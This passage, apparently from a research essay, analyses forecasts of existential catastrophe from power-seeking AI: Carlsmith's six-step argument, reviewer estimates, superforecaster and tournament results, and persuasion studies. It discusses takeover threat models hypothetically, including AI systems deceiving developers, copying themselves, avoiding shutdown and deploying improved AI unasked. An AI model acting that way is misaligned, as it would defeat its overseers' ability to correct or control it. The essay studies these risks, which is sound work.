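| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
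| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

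The median total is about 3 percent, slightly below Carlsmith's, but the highest total is more than three million times the lowest. The three highest totals all come from people who work on AI risk. Garfinkel also works on AI risk and his total is 0.4 percent, so working in the field did not by itself lead people to a high number.

Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2 percent, but for different reasons. Wallace thought people were unlikely to be able to build APS systems by 2070. His total would have been 11 percent with Carlsmith's figure for that step. The engineer was almost sure people could build them but expected warnings to prevent any very costly failure. With Carlsmith's figure for failures, the engineer's total would have been 15 percent.

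Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's. Their answers differ by a factor of 5 on alignment, 2.7 on disempowerment, 2.2 on timelines and 1.8 on failures. They nearly agree on incentives and on whether losing power would be a catastrophe. If Garfinkel had changed just his alignment answer to match Lifland's, his total would still have been only 2 percent.

### Did they disagree about the criticised premises?

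Goal-directedness first matters in part of Carlsmith's premise about incentives, which says that people will have strong incentives to build planners. Only Thorstad thought this less likely than not. But both Garfinkel and Thorstad raised doubts about goal-directedness at the alignment step. Garfinkel was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it and wary of relying on the idea that AI systems have "objectives". Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. They gave the two lowest probabilities for that step, 15 percent and 0.1 percent.

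The fragility of value matters mainly in the last step. Aschenbrenner gave that step 50 percent because he thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only slightly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. His reasoning is close to Grace's doubt about fragility, but their difference on this step explains only about a factor of two of the gap between his total and Carlsmith's. The computer scientist gave the last step a far lower probability, but may have misread the question.

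The reviewers' disagreement about a sudden jump in AI capabilities appears in the steps on failures and disempowerment. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct dangerous systems fairly easily unless AI rapidly improved itself or many systems kept up a deception for a long time. Kokotajlo saw many ways that useful warnings might never come. But these steps also depend on how competently governments and companies respond, and reviewers who agreed about takeoff could still disagree about that.

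Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave reasons of both kinds. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. By analogy, he suggested that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task, while the same hours by fourteen-year-olds might be very useful. If AI research crossed a similar gap in a weekend, nobody would get a warning. He also argued that a dangerous nanomachine whose design is 90 percent complete does not have 90 percent of the effect.

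This repeats the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and Carlsmith's position was close to Christiano's. He replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve. But he found it plausible that a single increase in an AI model's size could greatly improve the quality of its thinking.

The rest of their disagreement was about how developers would behave. Soares thought nobody would solve alignment in the short time between the arrival of the first sufficiently capable AI and someone using one, though he did not expect it to be harder than every other technical problem in history. He expected that if an AI drew up plans to kill everyone, its developers would retrain it until the plans no longer appeared, and then go ahead. Carlsmith thought developers who saw such plans would be far more alarmed. He also expected them to have years of experience with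 weaker systems by then.

Soares cited the coronavirus pandemic as evidence that societies fail to act on warnings. It cost about $10 trillion but did not end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. If an AI killed 50 million people before the world stopped it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that ignored them. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough to prompt such a response, but thought an AI was unlikely to be able to do that much harm without being able to do more.

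The reviewers therefore still disagreed about the criticised premises, but they also disagreed about timelines and the competence of human institutions, which the criticism had not targeted. Their reviews do not show whether anyone's overall probability of catastrophe had fallen, because each reviewer estimated the steps only once and nobody had published numbers for the same steps before 2018.

### The objection to multiplying many steps

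Soares also thought that the method itself produces numbers that are too low. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50 percent. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, while multiplying three gives about 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. A person could therefore lower the final estimate just by splitting the argument into more steps. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Their usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's low estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which he reached by multiplying the chances of several stages.

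Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes full account of the earlier steps, but people's estimates often don't. Suppose the pessimists are equally likely to be broadly right, in which case each of three steps has a 90 percent chance, or broadly wrong, in which case each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. The correct probability that all three steps come true is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5 percent. If the first step comes true, the pessimists are probably right, so a careful forecaster would then give the second step an 82 percent chance and, if that also comes true, the third 89 percent.

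Soares got 77 percent from the three-step version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix and 69 percent from the six-step version, and he thought both figures were too low. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44 percent, but he put his overall probability at 65 percent.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. His own three-step version uses 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again gives about 5 percent. As he acknowledged, this is a weak test, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. He had also rephrased the steps as ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, which gave about a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Soares replied that this did not help, because people would survive if any one of those steps went well. He wanted an argument in which survival also requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare,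 a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

Lifland made a similar complaint. He compared the future to a board game in which players aim for a position from which they can expect to win. For humanity, the safe position would be one in which no developer anywhere releases a system that takes power. He thought readers of Carlsmith's six steps would instead ask whether one system, or one group of systems, would take over, and so give too little weight to the number of developers who might each release such a system.

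Carlsmith accepted that the framing was useful but not that it settled the matter. Multiplying probabilities is the right approach for claims that require many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought that any version of the argument has to claim separately that AI will arrive, that alignment is a real problem and that people will fail to solve it. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. If people were certain to survive with all three and had a 30 percent chance without them, their overall chance would be 46 percent, about twice Soares's figure. He told Lifland that a good final state depends on too many other things, including misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to it.

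The size of the bias is hard to measure. Soares's and Kokotajlo's numbers are some evidence that it exists, but its strength probably varies from person to person. We should therefore be careful when comparing a multiplied total with a direct guess, such as an answer to the 2020 survey, because the method alone might account for some of the difference.

According to AI Impacts, the forecaster Peter Wildeford instead divided the possible futures up to 2100 into 13 scenarios and added the probabilities of those in which AI causes an existential catastrophe, for a total of about 25 percent. Of this, 14 percentage points came from rogue AI systems, 7 from people with well-behaved AI abusing animals or digital minds, and about 4 from people using AI to take over the world. Adding avoids the tendency of a long chain of premises to lower an estimate, but it may raise the estimate too much, since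 someone who lists many kinds of disaster and gives each a few percent will reach a large total.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry by Bates, drew nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty about the steps. When people are unsure of several steps by factors of ten or more, most combinations of plausible values include at least one very low number, so most of the resulting overall probabilities are low, although a few are high. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI was 1.6 percent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. But the fact that most plausible values are low is not enough to justify a low estimate, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 30 percent should still report a probability of 15.5 percent.

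Bensinger objected to the 5 percent more directly, in the discussion under Carlsmith's draft. That estimate amounts to 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, and he asked what the world would look like if the catastrophe were likely. One reader answered that people would pursue power much more single-mindedly, giving up their holidays to earn money, and would be much worse at coordinating, so that a nuclear war would have followed the Second World War. Another argued that very specific events usually don't happen, so an argument for one has to overcome a low starting probability. Carlsmith agreed that 5 percent might be too low, but said it sometimes seemed too high to him.

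### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, about the six steps. They first answered separately, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and revised their answers, with a final round in May 2023. The survey also covered the multiple-stage fallacy.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
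|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment | 40% | 58% |
| Failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Total** | **5%** | **1%** |

The numbers in the right-hand column are medians, so they do not multiply to 1 percent (the product is about 0.2 percent). The respondents were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, where the product of their figures is about twice his. For the last three steps, his product is about fifty times theirs. So they mostly accepted that people will build planning systems and find them hard to align, but they were optimistic because they believed people will contain the damage. They also doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily ruin the future.

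They gave higher probabilities when the event was broader and the deadline later. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. They gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, half the chance they gave APS systems, although the two definitions differ.

Carlsmith did not lower his estimate much in response. The forecasters' written arguments had hardly changed his mind, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would consider the risk lower than he did. He also thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, which forecasting skill would not help answer. But he conceded that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their low numbers should make him at least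 somewhat less worried. A larger forecasting tournament in 2022 had shown the same pattern, and together the two projects made him more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### From 5 percent to more than 10

Carlsmith is the only person in the table of steps with totals from two dates, and his total rose. In May 2022 he wrote in a note added to his report that his estimate for the same event by 2070 was now above 10 percent. The note contains no reasons for the change and no new numbers for the steps.

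His exchange with Soares suggests a possible reason. Soares had argued that an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage could probably go on to disempower everyone, and Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of raising the probability of disempowerment for this reason. That probability alone would have to rise from 40 to 78 percent to bring the total to 10 percent. He could also have reached 10 percent through smaller changes to several probabilities, so the exchange doesn't establish why his estimate changed.

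A year later, Carlsmith wrote that a consistent person should see at most a 50 percent chance that their probability of something will later double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 5 percent in 2021 should therefore have seen at most an even chance of ever reaching 10 percent. He added that people who consider a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, but that someone could reasonably expect the reverse with AI.

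His own six steps show how this can happen. In 2021 he gave a 52 percent chance (0.65 × 0.80) that APS systems would become feasible and that there would be strong incentives to build them. If he learned that both were true and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. He could therefore think it slightly more likely than not that his estimate would one day nearly double, with a 48 percent chance that it would instead fall to about zero. The progress of AI agents since 2021 has made both steps look more likely, and anyone who used his method would have raised their total.

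Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic at the end of October 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he would help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude. He still considered the existential risk from AI substantial and supported restraint in making AI more capable, but he thought working inside a leading AI company might be the most useful thing he could do about the risk.

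## Tests of whether arguments change estimates

Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments about his six steps and hardly changed his mind. Other researchers have recorded the estimates of larger groups before and after they encountered opposing arguments, but nobody seems to have done this with the critiques of the classic argument. A direct test would be to ask safety researchers for their estimates, give half of them *Takeoff speeds* or Shah's essay to read, and then ask everyone again. The existing studies used other arguments and mostly people who weren't safety researchers, so they are only indirect evidence about the critiques' effect.

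### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on existential risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, partly in teams. The institute designed the process to encourage both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to persuade one another.

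| Median estimate for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so different short-term expectations don't explain why they disagreed about extinction.

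Critics doubted that the tournament was a good test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird recalled that discussion within the teams had dwindled. If they are right, the superforecasters may have kept their low estimates because nobody had made a strong case to them.

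By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress in at least one case. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This similar accuracy gives no reason to trust one group over the other about extinction, and skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to the next seventy-five.

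### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, partly to test whether the tournament's critics were right. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The organisers chose eleven "sceptics" from people who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected all of them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

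The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, the definition covered only a collapse in which the world economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live on under AI control would not count, although Ord and Christiano would include it. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing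 on it might be misleading.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so the sceptics as a group did not clearly become more worried. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

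Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, all six would move in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time. The fall was probably not just chance, but the reasons the six gave mostly had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another now thought an AI takeover more likely to stop short of extinction or collapse, and the sixth gave no reason.

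The fifth person's change is a small example of reattribution. Their estimate fell because they moved probability from an outcome the study counted to one it did not. It might not have fallen if the study had defined existential catastrophe to include a permanent loss of control.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement in estimates. When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, each group's list of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the gap between the groups remained even though Rosenberg and colleagues had answered the main objection to the tournament.

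However, the way the sceptics were chosen made changes in their estimates less likely. All eleven had already taken part in the tournament and finished it with estimates below 1 percent. This excluded anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to give a higher estimate, so the second study tested persuasion on people who had already resisted it once.

### The questions that divided the groups

Participants also looked for "cruxes", which in this study were events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table lists six of these events, with each group's median estimates of the chance that the event happens and the chance of existential catastrophe if it does. For comparison, the groups' overall estimates at the start were 25 percent and 0.10 percent.

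| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| An AI writes better AI-writing software unasked and deploys it | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
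| Four published studies show AI systems developing instrumental goals | 65% | 14% | 21% | 0.15% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |

As few as eight concerned participants answered some of these questions, so small departures from 25 percent mean little.

None of the events explained most of the disagreement. The first event in the table explained the most, and learning whether it had happened would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point. Most of that change would come from a negative result, because concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without an AI showing these abilities. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold after a positive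 result, but they thought one very unlikely.

Disagreements about the longer term explained more of the gap between the groups. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median probability was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it after 2200. A question about this century alone therefore makes the groups look further apart than they are about AI's eventual effects.

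Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the disagreement about goals closely matches one of the three criticised premises.

The groups clearly disagreed about goal-directedness. Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool, much like the internet. Others accepted that it might have goals but saw no reason to think dangerous ones especially likely, arguing that only a small share of possible goals involve wanting people dead. Concerned participants replied that, because of instrumental convergence, an AI could be dangerous without wanting anyone dead. Garfinkel and Thorstad had questioned instrumental convergence in their reviews of Carlsmith's report.

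Takeoff came up only as part of the argument about timing. Concerned participants thought AI could pass quickly from human level to a dangerous superintelligence because it would speed up AI research, whereas sceptics expected long delays before anyone put new systems to use. None of the questions was about whether progress would be continuous. The closest were about a sudden gain in efficiency and about AI writing better AI, and both groups said they would be more worried if either happened. One concerned participant counted smooth progress among the sceptics' best arguments, because an AI trying to seize power would then face many other AIs that were nearly as capable and had their own reasons to stop it.

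Participants argued about **fragility of value**, although no question in the table covered it. One concerned participant wrote that an AI would probably not choose to keep humans around unless its developers aimed it at a "very narrow and delicate target". A sceptic expected AI to learn human values from human data. Another concerned participant answered that a system could copy human behaviour in training without acquiring the mental processes behind it.

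The fourth event in the table, the publication of several demonstrations of instrumental goals in AI systems, is the closest test of whether evidence for a premise would change anyone's total estimate. The median response in each group was no change at all. It was the same for a related question, about whether 40 percent of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue self-preservation and resources. The wording of the event may partly explain the result. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce to mean much, and one sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to contain one.

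Both groups would be swayed more if people they already trusted changed their minds. The last question named five researchers, Soares, Ngo, Nanda, Christiano and Shah, the last two of whom wrote the best-known critiques. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 percent to 6 percent, but the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics would be swayed if superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, and were not simply promising to follow people they trusted. Christiano, at least, has since become more worried.

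### AI researchers outside the safety community

Most people who build AI systems took no part in the debate about the classic argument, but many have answered surveys about the risk. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered one question about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. These researchers may have based their estimates partly on the public debate, but a survey at one date can't show what changed them.

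In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts what they knew about AI safety. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers.

Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. But 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many had evidently arrived at something like this part of the classic argument without learning its technical name. Opinion was more divided on whether future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 37 percent agreed that they would.

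People who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The correlation also doesn't show whether the familiarity or the worry came first.

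Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. This is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the link between knowledge and worry, since they knew the concepts, rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, and had probably chosen their careers because they were worried. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent about 80 hours on the arguments and remained sceptical, which counts against the simplest version of Field's explanation.

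Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about persuasion than the correlation. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment and one by Aschenbrenner on the near future of AI. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became very slightly more worried, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so about 22 would have read each passage, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Respondents also read for only a few minutes, which makes the experiment a weak test of what a long argument can do.

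### Newcomers and experts

Kestin and Soares found that people's estimates changed. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a physicist, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

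| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The groups had started with similar estimates, so their starting points do not explain why they diverged. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the objections, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. But the experts' decline comes from only two people, far too few to support an explanation.

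People who attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are an unusual group, as their high starting estimates show. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answers they thought he wanted. The survey came immediately after the event, so we can't tell whether anyone still held the new view a month later. It could also have missed some changes because the answer ranges were wide. An expert who went from 22 to 38 percent would have given the same answer twice.

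Still, people who have already heard an argument would plausibly respond to it less. If that was true of the critiques, they would have most affected people just entering the field, hardly any of whom had published an earlier estimate. This fits the recollection, from Garfinkel's question-and-answer session, that the community's membership had changed more than its members' views had.

### Applying the results to the critiques' readers

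Safety researchers who read the critiques differed from the people in these studies in ways that could have made them easier or harder to persuade.

Safety researchers probably trusted critics such as Christiano and Shah more than the sceptics and the concerned participants trusted each other's reasoning. The sceptics distrusted the concerned participants' long theoretical arguments, and the concerned participants distrusted the sceptics' comparisons with past technologies. Christiano and Shah shared their readers' methods and their belief that AI safety was important, so a safety researcher had less reason to dismiss their objections. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their probability for the classic scenario, which suggests that such readers could change their minds about one route to catastrophe. A study of opponents arguing over the total risk would detect such a change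 only if the total also moved.

Safety researchers also had years instead of weeks to reconsider their views. A researcher might read an essay, resist it, and accept it two years later after seeing how AI had developed. But researchers who had built careers on AI risk or published an estimate had more reason to defend their views than a magazine reader or someone at a lecture. Some, like Shah, simply repeated an old number.

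Over a longer period, events other than arguments can also change estimates. In the adversarial collaboration, news about policy was the most common reason concerned participants gave for lowering their estimates, even though the study lasted only eight weeks and was designed to have them argue. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers saw much larger changes in AI itself.

Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention. The organisers asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. With about ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant gave a 37 percent chance of existential catastrophe in that scenario. With about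 an hour, the median was 17 percent, so the scenario went from raising their estimate of the risk to slightly lowering it. Slightly different people answered each time, but the reversal is a reason for caution about any quick conditional estimate, including Shah's 70 percent for a sudden jump.
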